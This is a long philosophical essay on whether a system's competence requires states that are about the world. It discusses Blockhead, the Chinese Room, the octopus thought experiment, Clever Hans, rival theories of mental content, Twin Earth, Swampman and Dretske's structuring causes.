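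Dennett suggested amending the definition to require that a system reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on the system's internal workings. He also doubts that it is the right condition, since human beings may only postpone the exponential growth, as a trimmed version of his machine might do for a short test. And a computer could imitate a person by calculating the movements of every particle in the person's body, solving the same equations repeatedly with no exponential search. Block thinks this computer arguably wouldn't be thinking either, though he acknowledges that his case for this is incomplete.

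Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, develops the objection from size into a definition. The "intelligence density" of a system S is

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where N(S) is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C(S) is the length of a complete description of the system. Two outputs are independent if having one of them doesn't help to give a shorter description of the other. A system *memorises* if its description has to grow along with the number of outputs. It *knows* a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of outputs grows without limit.

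Multiplication shows the difference between a general method and a lookup table. A table of single-digit products takes about 700 bits, and rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits take about 100 more. These 800 bits are enough to multiply numbers of any length, given scratch paper. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so the density, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of pairs divided by the number of bits, is roughly 6.6n/800 and increases with n. By Choi's estimate, a table of 10,000 products takes about 70,000 bits and is no help with a product it doesn't contain.

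Choi applies the measure to a small Blockhead that stores one reply for every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries of about 1,300 bits each, or roughly 10⁴⁰³ bits in total. Its density is therefore around 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

Choi also argues that Searle's rulebook must contain a method for working out answers. People can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers, and a finite book can't list the answers to infinitely many questions. If so, the Chinese Room can't just be a clerk looking up stored replies, as Blockhead does. The proof doesn't rule out Block's original machine, however, because it only has to converse for an hour, and only finitely many different questions can be typed in that time. That machine would be too large to exist physically, but it is still possible in principle.

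The compression reply therefore doesn't answer Block's objection to the behavioural definition. The quantity C measures what is inside the system, so Choi agrees with Block that two systems could behave alike for an hour and differ in whether they know anything. The reply does show, however, that no machine people can build could cope with a very wide range of new conversations by looking them up in a table.

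Choi goes further and claims to refute Searle's premise about syntax and semantics wherever we can specify which answers are correct. Choi argues that meaning in such domains just is the selection and ordering of functions that produces correct answers. Searle could reply that he allowed the room to give correct answers from the start and asked whether they meant anything to it. Choi identifies aboutness with the existence of the finite rule that generates the outputs, and describes this as "a competing frame rather than a refutation" of Searle. But Choi gives no reason to accept that frame to someone who thinks a representation must stand for something beyond the rule itself.

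### The octopus

In 2020 Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that, unlike Blockhead, learns, but only from text. *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) retells a version in which two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. The octopus, which is superintelligent but knows no English, taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering both castaways itself. Its replies may fit the conversation, but it seems not to know what "coconut" means.

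Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail eventually. When a castaway being chased by a bear asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, they think the octopus will have nothing useful to say. So the story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about competence. The prediction has held up poorly for language models, which learn from vastly more text than two castaways could send and now handle such requests easily. The claim about meaning could still be true, depending partly on whether words learned from text alone can refer to things like coconuts.

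Grzankowski thinks that requiring the octopus to comprehend the signals as meaningful is too demanding, because it comes close to requiring that the octopus already understand language. He instead requires that a system handle its signals at least partly *because of* what they mean. Dretske offered an account of how a physical system could do this. The octopus appears to fail this requirement, since it would find the same patterns in the messages whatever "coconut" stood for.

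### What Clever Hans could really do

Clever Hans was a real horse who seemed to do arithmetic in the early twentieth century. Asked for 7 × 2, he tapped his hoof fourteen times. Investigators tested him with and without a crowd, with and without blinders, and with his usual handler or someone else. They found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, because he was responding to people's slight, unintentional movements. Many researchers who test animals now hide their faces for this reason.

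Hans's real competence was in reading people. Investigators discovered this without examining his brain, by separating two things that normally went together, the right answer and a person who knew it. The same method can show that a language model relies on a question's wording when it seems to rely on the subject matter. It could never expose Blockhead, whose table includes a sensible reply to every variation the investigators could type in the time allowed.

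Hans presumably perceived the people in front of him, and his perceptions guided his tapping. So he did have states about the world, but they weren't about numbers.

### Inflexibility and insensitivity to meaning

Grzankowski distinguishes two defects in these cases. A system may be inflexible, able only to follow a script, or insensitive to what its symbols mean. He thinks that Blockhead and the Chinese Room have both defects and that the octopus has only the second. He is right about the room as he describes it, where the man works through tables and flowcharts. But in Searle's argument the room can run any program, including one that learns or simulates a whole brain, so it need not be inflexible.

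| Case | Is it inflexible? | Is it insensitive to meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Blockhead | Yes, it only retrieves stored replies | Apparently, since it only matches strings |
| Chinese Room | Only with some rulebooks | Searle infers this from the rules' use of shape alone |
| Octopus | No, it learns and generalises | The story assumes so |
| Clever Hans | At arithmetic, yes; at reading people, no | To numbers, yes; to people's movements, no |

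A system can also be inflexible even though its inner states represent the world. A frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing is inflexible, but on many theories its inner state is about food and makes it snap for that reason. So when a machine learns to cope with new cases, we lose one reason to deny that it understands, but the other may remain. Our confidence that Blockhead is mindless also doesn't justify the same confidence about the octopus, since Blockhead seems mindless mainly because it just looks things up, which the octopus doesn't do.

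### Do the cases show a lack of aboutness or assume it?

Blockhead is the best case for thinking that competence isn't enough for understanding. If such a machine is possible at all, then sensible behaviour doesn't guarantee thought, however varied the behaviour is. But Block bases this conclusion on the crudeness of the machine's processing, and doesn't argue that its states aren't about anything. The stored sentences are about things in the way that a guidebook's sentences are, because of the people who wrote them. The machine plausibly adds no aboutness of its own, but that is a further claim that needs a theory of what aboutness is.

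The other two imaginary cases, the Chinese Room and the octopus, are directly about meaning, but they mostly assume its absence. From inside the Chinese Room, we can tell that the *man* doesn't know what the symbols mean. To conclude that the whole system has no states about hamburgers, Searle also needs the premises that syntax doesn't suffice for semantics and that nothing else about the system supplies any. The octopus case depends on the stipulation that the octopus has learned "only" statistics. To predict the castaways' messages well enough, it might have had to form inner states that tracked the islands, the weather and the supply of coconuts. Calling those states statistical doesn't settle whether they would be *about* the islands, which is the question in dispute.

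## What makes a state be about one thing and not another?

Whether the octopus's states could be about the islands depends on what gives any state its content. Philosophers have tested many of their answers on a simpler animal, the frog, which snaps at flies and sometimes at bees. The state that makes it snap could be about flies, food, or small dark moving things. Theories of content differ on which it is, and on whether a system could be competent without having any states about the world.

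### Correlation and causes

On the simplest causal theory, states of type R represent Cs if and only if Cs cause Rs. Since both flies and bees cause the frog's state, the theory implies that the state is about flies-or-bees, and that the frog makes no error when it responds to a bee. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that the problem also arises when no one makes an error. If Mick's talk of a childhood dog reminds Scott of a childhood cat, Scott has made no mistake, but the theory implies that his thought is about cats or talk of dogs.

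Under Dretske's stricter correlation, which he called indication, R indicates C only if the probability of C is 1, given R and suitable background conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells, but it would stop doing so if people made the buttons out of nuts and squirrels began to press them. Similarly, the frog's state doesn't indicate flies in places where bees also trigger it. But, as with the tree rings, a state can't be mistaken about what it indicates.

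Jerry Fodor proposed another solution in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. On his account, if bees trigger the state only because flies do, and not the reverse, then the state is about flies and bees trigger it by mistake. This works well for a person who mistakes a cow for a horse on a dark night, but less well for the frog, because flies and bees both trigger its state by being small, dark and moving. Neither connection seems to depend on the other, so the theory seems to make the state about small dark moving things. The theory also applies only to an "intact" perceiver, which brings in an idea of normal functioning that correlation doesn't supply.

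If correlation were enough to make a state about something, tree rings would be about the tree's age, even though they have no competence. It would be much harder to find a competent system whose states weren't about anything, because any system that adjusts to changes around it has states that correlate with those changes.

### What a state is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Natural selection preserved hearts because they pumped, so pumping is their function and thumping isn't. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function, so we can say something has gone wrong with it. Teleosemantics uses the same idea to explain how a state can be wrong. The state, or the system that makes or uses it, has a function, and things don't always go as that function requires.

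If these functions are to explain original aboutness, they can't depend on anyone's intentions. But they needn't come from evolution. David Papineau allows that they can come from learning, and Dretske appeals to conditioning, in which an animal comes to rely on a state because doing so has been rewarded.

In Dretske's version, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He saw that certain ocean bacteria pose a problem for this view. Their tiny internal magnets pull them towards magnetic north, and so down to the oxygen-free mud they need, but someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. We could say that the magnets misrepresent where the mud is, or that they correctly indicate the local magnetic field and the bacteria are unlucky. Dretske suggested in 1986 that only a creature able to keep learning new signs of the same thing could represent that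 thing rather than its signs. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list of signs is finite after all. Dretske later dropped the requirement as a general condition on having content.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at the "consumer", the system that uses the state. In the frog this is the prey-catching system, which helped the frog's ancestors survive only when there was food where the tongue landed. The state is therefore about food. It can be unreliable and still be about food, as long as it matched the presence of food often enough to help those ancestors survive.

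Karen Neander works out what a state is about by looking at the system that produces it. A frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement, but they can't detect nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. Neander concludes that the frog's state is about something small, dark and moving.

Suppose an experimenter tosses a lead pellet past the frog, which swallows it. On Millikan's theory the frog's state is wrong because the pellet isn't food, while on Neander's it is right because the pellet is small and dark, and the frog is just unlucky that it isn't food. Neander's theory still allows for error, because a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch the experimenter's hand, which isn't small.

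Fodor, who had once devised a teleological theory himself, came to think that selection can't decide between these contents. If all the flies in a pond, and only the flies, are small dark moving things, then snapping at flies is just as useful as snapping at small dark moving things. Defenders of teleosemantics reply that selection depends on causes. Hearts both pump and thump, for example, but they were selected for pumping because that is what helped animals survive. This reply doesn't settle the frog's case, because frogs got fed by responding to small dark moving things. Getting fed and responding to such things both helped cause the selection, so a theory needs a further rule for choosing between them.

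Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu, an imaginary species of colour-blind animals, shows how Millikan's and Neander's theories differ. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things cause. They like the sensation, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way, even if no living kimu has ever seen a snorf or could recognise one. Pietroski finds this hard to believe, because the kimu would happily join a crowd of snorf that had a red flag. On Neander's theory, the state is about red. Millikan accepts her own theory's result and replies that what a state represents may differ from what triggers it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could not represent something as food, because nutritional value is invisible.

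Teleosemantics is also hard to extend from frogs to people. People can think about unicorns, which never existed and so could not have helped anyone's ancestors, and they can want to do something that nobody has wanted to do before. Kim Sterelny therefore applies the theory only to innate representations, and expects "appalling difficulties" for anyone who applies it directly to human beliefs and desires. The hope is that complex thoughts are built from simple ones, but philosophers disagree about which thoughts are simple and how they combine.

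On teleosemantic theories, what a creature's states are about depends on its history, so two physically identical creatures can be equally competent while their states are about different things. A creature that came together by chance, like Donald Davidson's Swampman, could catch flies as well as any frog while having no states about anything.

### Inner maps

The frog's state simply switches on when its trigger appears. A map represents in another way, because the relations between points on the map mirror the relations between places. Artiga (2026) defines "structuralism" as the view that such structural representations are a distinctive and paradigmatic kind of representation because a system uses the correspondence to accomplish a task. More exactly, there is a mapping f from inner states to things in the world, a relation R between the inner states and a relation S between the things,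 such that

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b))

for all the inner states a and b.

Nicholas Shea's leading example is the place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate each other. Before a rat sets off, its place cells can fire in a sequence that corresponds to a route. If the rat uses such sequences to choose short routes, it relies on the match between which cells activate each other and which spots are close together. A new wall between two neighbouring spots would make the rat's map wrong.

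But correspondences are as easy to find as the mappings that let Egan's adding machine multiply. Bertrand Russell claimed in 1927, in a passage quoted in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, that when we infer from perceptions, "it is only structure that we can validly infer". The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 with a theorem that *Is Structure Not Enough* explains. Any collection with the right number of members has relations between them with any structure we like. So if we learn only that the world has a certain structure, we learn almost nothing except how many things it contains.

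A small example shows why. Ashby, Barton and Corley are villages along a road, from south to north. The relation "is the next village north of" holds for two pairs, (Barton, Ashby) and (Corley, Barton). Take a cup, a spoon and a plate, and match them with the villages in that order. Let R be the relation that holds only for (spoon, cup) and (plate, spoon). Under R, the kitchen items have exactly the same structure as the villages have along the road. We could do the same for any other relation between the villages, such as which owes money to which. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, and a relation can include or leave out each pair, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations among the kitchen items, including one to match any relation between the villages.

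The usual reply is that R is just a list of pairs and not a real relation. *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* (2019) defends Russell with a reply of this kind, drawing on Rudolf Carnap's idea that the relations must be real, physical ones that people can experience. Shea sets similar conditions for representation. The relation between the inner states has to affect what the system does next, and the correspondence has to help explain how the system came to succeed at its task. The spoon's bearing R to the cup has no effects on anything, unlike one place cell's activating another in the rat's brain.

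This reply rules out the silly correspondences but leaves some serious ones. The rat's map would fit a second arena of the same shape equally well, even if the rat had never visited it. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes a reading of Russell on which knowledge of structure is far from trivial, but even on that reading we would know only how objects are related, not which objects they are. The rat's map seems to be of the first arena because places in that arena make the cells fire. So a structural theory still has to include causal connections or history. Shea, in *Naturalising Representational Content*, accepts something like this and argues that no single relation fixes content in every case.

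On the structuralist view, any system that succeeds by exploiting a correspondence has states about the world. Other systems may succeed without one, as the frog does with a mere trigger. We can't tell from structuralism alone how much competence is possible without a correspondence.

### Conceptual roles

Conceptual role theories hold that a state's meaning depends on what leads to it and what it leads to, including other states and, in many versions, perception and action. For example, someone who has the concept "and" will infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and will infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" together with "it is wet". On these theories, such inferences give the concept its content.

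These theories handle terms without a clear referent better than causal theories do. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent in the world. No perpetual motion machine has ever caused a thought, but people know that such a machine would need no fuel and that it is physically impossible.

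One difficulty is holism. If a concept's content depends on all its connections to other concepts, then learning that whales are mammals changes the content of "whale", "mammal", "sea" and everything connected to them. Two people with slightly different beliefs would then never share a concept. A defender can say that only some connections matter, but has to explain which ones.

The theory must also explain how concepts come to be about anything outside the network. If only inner relations count, Newman's objection applies again, since the same pattern of inferences could fit many subject matters. Ned Block, who defended conceptual role semantics in 1986, questioned whether a conceptual role is content or only helps determine it. His version included links to the senses and to behaviour, which help but make part of the theory causal, with the problems that causal theories have. These links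 may also not be enough to settle what a concept is about, as Hilary Putnam argued with Twin Earth, a planet where the stuff that people call water has a different chemistry.

On theories that base a state's content on its role in inference, any system that really reasons has states with content, though those states may not be about the world. A system that talks well without reasoning may have no content. Blockhead, an imagined machine that looks up its replies in a table, prints "then you'll need an umbrella" after "it's raining" without inferring one from the other.

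### Beliefs as successful predictions

So far, each theory has looked for a relation between an inner state and something else. Dennett thinks this is the wrong place to begin. One could predict a chess computer's moves by studying its circuits (the physical stance) or its program (the design stance), but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose a good move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. We work out what a system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and then predict that it will act rationally. In his view, if this strategy works reliably and in detail, the system has those beliefs, because there is nothing more to having them.

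On Dennett's account, a system can have beliefs about the world without a separate inner state for each one. In one of his examples, a programmer says of a rival chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is useful and true, but the program contains no explicit rule to do so. If this account is right, understanding could require aboutness without requiring representations in the usual sense.

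Dennett holds that if "fly", "food" and "small dark thing" predict the frog's behaviour equally well, there is no further fact about which is correct. He applies this to people too, using the example of someone who wants to sleep until the 25th century and builds a robot to carry and protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make deals with other robots, and it may adopt plans that its owner never foresaw. Dennett argues that if the robot's aboutness is merely derived, then so is that of human beings, who are in effect survival machines for genes.

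Many philosophers find it hard to accept that there is no fact about what they are thinking beyond what would predict their behaviour. Blockhead is also a problem for this view, because for the hour of its conversation, an interpreter would predict its replies best by attributing Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it. Dennett can point to how the machine works and deny that it has those beliefs, but then having a belief depends on more than what best predicts behaviour.

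Apart from such cases, an interpretation theory implies that any richly competent system has states that are about things, because attributing beliefs to such a system is the best way to predict what it will do.

### Aboutness from experience

Looking at a red cup seems to present a red cup to the viewer, without interpretation or a history of selection. According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, this kind of aboutness comes from conscious experience itself, and all other aboutness derives at least partly from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes this moderate version from a strong one, on which only conscious states are about anything, and a weak one, on which conscious states are just some of the states that are about something.

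One argument for the theory imagines a brain in a vat that receives the same stimulation as an ordinary person's brain. Such a brain could seemingly believe it was lying on a beach, although it has never had the usual causal connections with beaches. Another argument is that only experience makes content definite. No physical fact about a brain or its surroundings seems to settle whether someone is thinking of rabbits or of undetached rabbit parts, because the two always occur together. Saul Kripke's "quus" raises a problem like that of the pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000. Quus gives the same results as "plus" for numbers below 57 and 5 otherwise, so someone who had never added larger numbers could have meant either. Defenders of the theory say that thinking of rabbits feels different from thinking of rabbit parts.

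Many philosophers doubt that abstract thoughts have distinctive feelings of this kind. The argument also implies that consciousness is something beyond the physical facts, since its premises are that all those facts together leave a thought's content open and that consciousness settles it. Many of its supporters don't want that conclusion, and anyone with good reason to think the mind is physical has equally good reason to reject one of the premises.

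People also have beliefs that they aren't thinking about. Most people believe that grass is green even while they are asleep. John Searle treats such beliefs as dispositions to have conscious thoughts, and others say that they get their content from their connections to conscious states. Uriah Kriegel says that their content depends on how an ideal, conscious interpreter would interpret them.

The philosopher of mind Philip Woodward argues that no number of causal relations can make one thing be about another. If so, a machine without experience could have any degree of competence and still lack original aboutness. But the theory doesn't show that machines lack experience. It is also compatible with a causal theory, because consciousness might itself consist in causal relations to the environment.

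### Information, use and the missing standard

Naturalistic theories, which explain aboutness using only what the natural sciences recognise, have largely converged on two conditions, which Millière and Buckner call the information condition and the use condition. The state must reliably carry information about what it represents, and that information must guide the system's behaviour, so that altering the state would change the behaviour in an intelligible way. Researchers can test both conditions in artificial networks, using probes to check what information a state carries and interventions to check whether the network uses it.

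The frog's state meets both conditions for being about flies. It usually occurs when flies are near, and if we blocked it, the frog would stop snapping at them. But it meets them equally well for being about flies-or-bees, or about small dark moving things. The conditions cover what triggers a state and what it causes, but they don't determine which occurrences are mistakes. A state could also meet both by being a link in a causal chain, without representing anything.

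Appealing to function gives a standard for what a state is about, but Millikan and Neander derive different standards for the frog from the same evolutionary history. An artefact's designers can settle which standard applies, but the aboutness they give it is only derived, like the vending machine's.

### Do the theories assume what they should explain?

Theories of content typically start with a system that already represents things and explain why its states represent one thing and not another. Wu asks the prior question of how a physical system comes to represent anything, and argues that five major frameworks, including teleosemantics, can't answer it without assuming a system that already represents.

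Wu objects to the idea of use, not to natural selection, which involves no representation. A selected state that varies with the environment counts as a representation only if it belongs to a system that uses it in the right way, and Wu takes this to mean using it *as* a guide to what it represents. But a system that does this already represents things. If we explain that ability by an earlier organisation of the system, the same question arises about that organisation, and so on. Calling the organisation innate only moves the question to the animal's ancestors.

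Wu accepts that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Classical geneticists could take genes for granted because they were explaining inheritance, not genes. Wu thinks the present case is more like explaining the first thing that replicated by appealing to genetic replication. A better theory would have to describe the system before the change without any concept that presupposes representation, and then make the change understandable.

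Teleosemantics can reply that its account doesn't presuppose a system that already represents. Millikan doesn't seem to require the consumer of a representation to be a cognitive system. The mechanism that fires a frog's tongue uses the frog's visual state in a purely causal sense, and we can describe how selection preserved that arrangement without mentioning content. On this account, the state comes to represent food when selection preserves the mechanism because the state correlated with food.

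A drawback of this reply is that it counts very simple systems, perhaps including bacteria, as representing things. Wu wants to explain a more demanding kind of representation, in which a state's errors count as failures within the system's own organisation, and can say that the frog's tongue mechanism lacks it. So Wu's argument challenges those who use teleosemantics to explain minds like ours, more than it refutes the theory itself. They have to show how the frog's kind of representation could develop into the more demanding kind.

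### Where the theories stand on separation

The theories disagree about the frog and about whether a competent system could have no states about the world.

| Theory | What is the frog's state about? | Could a competent system have no states about the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Flies or bees, or whatever else triggers it | Hardly, if it responds to its surroundings |
| Teleosemantics | Food (Millikan), or something small, dark and moving (Neander) | Yes, if it lacks the right history |
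| Structural correspondence | It is a detector, so not a clear case of representation | Yes, if it succeeds without exploiting a correspondence |
| Conceptual role | Not much, since it has few connections to other states | Yes, if it works like Blockhead or its concepts have no links to the world |
| Interpretation | Whatever best predicts the frog's behaviour, with perhaps no single answer | No, once its competence is rich enough |
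| Conscious experience | Nothing, unless it is conscious or suitably related to conscious states | Yes, if it has no experience |

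## Does what a state is about make any difference to what a system does?

On several theories of content, a system could deal competently with the world even if none of its states were about the world. The clearest cases are imaginary duplicates who are physically identical to an ordinary person but whose thoughts, on these theories, are about something else or about nothing.

In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" is a different compound, XYZ, that looks and tastes like H₂O. In 1750, when nobody on either planet knows what either liquid is made of, a man called Oscar has a physical duplicate on Twin Earth (leaving aside the water in their bodies). Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ, so Putnam concluded that what is in speakers' heads doesn't settle what their words mean. Tyler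 Burge and others argued that the same is true of thoughts. When the two men are thirsty, they make the same movements towards the tap, although only Oscar is thinking about H₂O.

Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987) is a more extreme case. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroying Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turning the tree into an exact physical replica of him. Swampman then greets and jokes with Davidson's friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that although no one would notice the substitution, Swampman has no beliefs, desires or perceptions on teleosemantic theories or on Davidson's own, because his states lack the right history.

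These cases suggest an argument for separating competence from aboutness:

1. Physical duplicates that receive the same stimulation make the same movements.
2. Physical duplicates can have states about different things, and one of them can have states about nothing.
3. So a system could be just as competent if its states were about nothing.
4. So what a system's states are about never helps to explain what it does.

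The first premise is hard to deny as long as it concerns only movements. Oscar drinks water and his double drinks XYZ, so in a sense they do different things, but that is because different liquids come out of their taps.

The second premise depends on the theory of content. Twin Earth supports only its first half, because both men are thinking about something. The second half depends on Swampman having no thoughts about anything, but Dennett would say that he has beliefs, because attributing them is the best way to predict what he will do. Even people who agree with Dennett have to deny Swampman some of Davidson's thoughts. Swampman can't remember Davidson's childhood, and he is wrong if he thinks he is going home to his own house.

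Even if both premises are true, 4 doesn't follow from 3. Suppose a locksmith copies a key, and a scrap of metal happens to have exactly the same shape. Both the copy and the scrap will open the door. The copying adds nothing to the key's ability to turn the lock, but it explains why the key has the right shape. Similarly, what a state is about might explain how a system came to be competent, even if a duplicate that arose by chance could do the same things without it.

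### Living with Swampman

Many defenders of teleosemantics accept that Swampman has no thoughts and argue that we shouldn't trust the intuition that he does. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of his old Toyota Tercel. The needle on the copy's "fuel gauge" doesn't move as the tank empties. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do its job, though we might want to call it broken. Dretske thought we should correct our intuitions about Swampman in the same way.

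Other defenders compare their theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. People in 1700 would have called XYZ water if they had found some, and on Putnam's view they would have been wrong. If teleosemantics is a discovery about what thoughts are, we could be equally wrong to say that Swampman has them.

Consciousness makes this harder to accept. Many philosophers think a person's experience at a given moment depends only on the physical state of their body at that moment. If so, Swampman sees red when Davidson would have, and it seems to him that something red is in front of him, which looks like a state that is about something. Dretske avoided the problem by denying that Swampman is conscious. Those who think he is conscious have to say either that he can have a sensation of red without anything seeming red to him, or that how things seem to him can't be true or false in the usual sense.

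Another reply is that Swampman lacks content only briefly. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes a simple machine that moves along a line and stops at a power source. It keeps a record r of its distance from the start of the line, subtracts this from a stored number t, and drives its wheels according to the difference,

δ = t − r

until δ reaches zero. If the power source is at 10 metres and the machine is at 4, then δ is 6. Suppose that an earthquake in a workshop assembled this machine by chance, and that another accident soon changes t to 12, so that the machine stops 2 metres past the power source. Shea argues that there is no fact yet about whether it has failed or has just acquired a new destination. But if it has already recharged at 10 metres a few times, those visits help explain why it is still running and still tends to go there. Stopping at 12 is then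 a failure, and we can explain it by saying that the machine misrepresented its distance from the source.

Shea applies this to two monkeys that lightning creates in a swamp. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. At first, neither is getting anything right or wrong. The first monkey soon eats some grapes, which helps keep it alive and reinforces its way of reaching, so its states begin to have content. Shea finds this easier to accept than the more usual teleosemantic view, on which the states of a creature without an evolutionary history would have no content even after a lifetime of learning.

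The new monkey can be competent at the first moment even if nothing counts as success then, because we can choose the task ourselves. If the task is to get hold of grapes, the first monkey can do it reliably from the start and the second can't. So Shea's theory still separates competence from aboutness, though only for a short time in any creature that learns or keeps itself alive.

The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* proposes a version of teleosemantics that would give Swampman thoughts immediately. It requires only that the best explanation treат his thoughts as optimised to match the world, much as wanting to win explains a grandmaster's moves. This removes the problem, but it brings the theory close to Dennett's and makes it unclear what the history of selection contributes.

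### Can psychology leave content out?

The worry raised by imaginary duplicates also applies to ordinary people. Neurons respond to chemicals and electrical signals, not to what those signals are about. *It Is What You Think* quotes a comparison Dretske made in 1990. If a brick breaks a window, it makes no difference that the brick came from Hoboken. The fact that certain brain states are beliefs and desires may seem equally irrelevant to the movements they cause.

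Jerry Fodor gave this worry a precise form in 1980, under the name "methodological solipsism". He argued that mental processes are formal, meaning that they deal only with the shapes of symbols, like the rules in Searle's Chinese Room. Even valid reasoning can work like this, since a machine could get from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it rains" to "the match is off" just by comparing shapes.

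Fodor thought psychologists should still talk about content. In his view, computing consists in transforming representations, so a theory of mental computation must also be a theory of representation. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, remarks that content nonetheless seemed to have no role in Fodor's account, like a chaperone who is "there mostly for appearances' sake".

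Stephen Stich's syntactic theory of mind, which he set out in 1983, holds that the laws of psychology should mention only the formal properties of inner states and the causal relations between them. He argued that if an exact replica replaced someone overnight, whatever explained the person's behaviour should also explain the replica's. Any difference between the two, including a difference in what their states are about, is therefore irrelevant to psychology. Talk of what a state is about may still be useful, in the way that it is useful to say that lightning "wants" to reach the ground.

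A defender of content can reply that content lets us group cases that a formal theory might separate. One person smells smoke, another hears an alarm and a third reads a warning in Finnish. All three head for the exit because they believe the building is on fire. A formal theory can explain each person's movements but may miss what the three people have in common. Stich could answer that if the three inner states lead to the same inferences and actions, the theory can group them by those effects.

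Knoll thinks the answer depends on the process. Early vision is largely closed off from what a person believes, so a theorist can identify each of its states by its fixed place in the computation. In ordinary reasoning, by contrast, almost any information may be relevant to any other. A detective may learn that a muddy boot matters, and later that it doesn't, while continuing to suspect the same person. The suspicion's connections to other thoughts keep changing, and we identify it as the same suspicion by its content. Knoll concludes that psychology can explain the closed-off processes without content but needs content to explain reasoning. He adds that a state may have content even where the content explains nothing.

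### Content as a gloss

Egan agrees that talk about content is useful but thinks that most of it lies outside the scientific theory. One of her examples comes from David Marr's account of vision, published in 1982. An early stage of vision takes in the light intensity at each point of the image on the retina and finds where the intensity changes sharply. If I is the array of intensities and G is a bell-shaped function that blurs the image slightly, this filter computes

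∇²(G ∗ I)

The symbol ∗ stands for the blurring, and ∇² for a kind of second derivative. The result changes sign where the intensity changes sharply.

The filter would compute the same function if it were part of an ear, or if light behaved differently. Egan therefore says that its mathematical content, the numbers its inputs and outputs stand for, belongs to the theory itself. The filter helps animals see because, in our world, sharp changes at several degrees of blurring usually come from physical features such as object boundaries. So theorists say that later states represent edges. Egan calls this kind of content an "intentional gloss". It shows how the mathematics explains the ability to see, and it depends partly on what the theorist's audience wants to know.

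She illustrates this with Visua, an imaginary device whose states vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, light behaves so differently that the same states in a physically identical device vary with shadows, and tracking shadows helps animals there to see. The two devices compute the same function with the same parts. A textbook written for both planets would have to say that they represent "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. In Egan's story, readers on Earth find this textbook hard to use. She argues that "edge" is more convenient than "edgedow" for people on Earth, but no better as a scientific description.

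Whether a response counts as a mistake also depends on what we are trying to explain. In poor light, the device may respond to a shadow as it normally does to an edge. It has computed its usual function correctly, but we call the result an error because we are trying to explain how the animal sees its surroundings.

Egan still accepts that a complete theory has to include facts about the environment, such as the link between sharp changes in intensity and the boundaries of objects. But she denies that any natural relation singles out edges as the one thing the states represent. Shea could reply that if a correlation with edges explains why the animal succeeds, that is a good reason to say its states represent edges. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how definite content has to be.

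Another difficulty is that someone has to give the gloss. Theorists choose how to describe the device to suit their purposes, and those purposes are themselves about something. If the aboutness of the theorists' thoughts is also just a gloss, it isn't clear whose purposes that gloss serves. Egan says that cognitive science should explain the aboutness of ordinary thoughts, not assume it. This is reasonable, but her account leaves that explanation for later.

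### Dretske on why the wiring is as it is

Dretske wanted a state's content to help explain what a system does. Grzankowski quotes the standard for intelligence that Dretske (1993) set in *Can intelligence be artificial?*: "The thinking must – sometimes at least – explain the doing". Grzankowski compares a patient whose leg kicks when the doctor taps the knee with one who kicks the doctor in revenge for an injection. The movements may be alike, but only the second patient kicks because of what they think.

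It is hard to see how meaning could be a cause. Dretske imagined a soprano who sings a word that means love, and whose voice shatters a glass. The glass broke because of the note's pitch, and the same sound would have broken it whatever the word meant.

Dretske's solution was to distinguish two questions about the same event. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates them with a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a hot day. The first question is what set it off. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. Dretske calls this the triggering cause. The second question is why the thermostat controls the garage door and not, say, the air conditioner. Perhaps an open door cools the house or lets the dog out, or perhaps somebody wired it up as a joke. This reason is the structuring cause,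 and more detail about the strip and the circuit would not reveal it.

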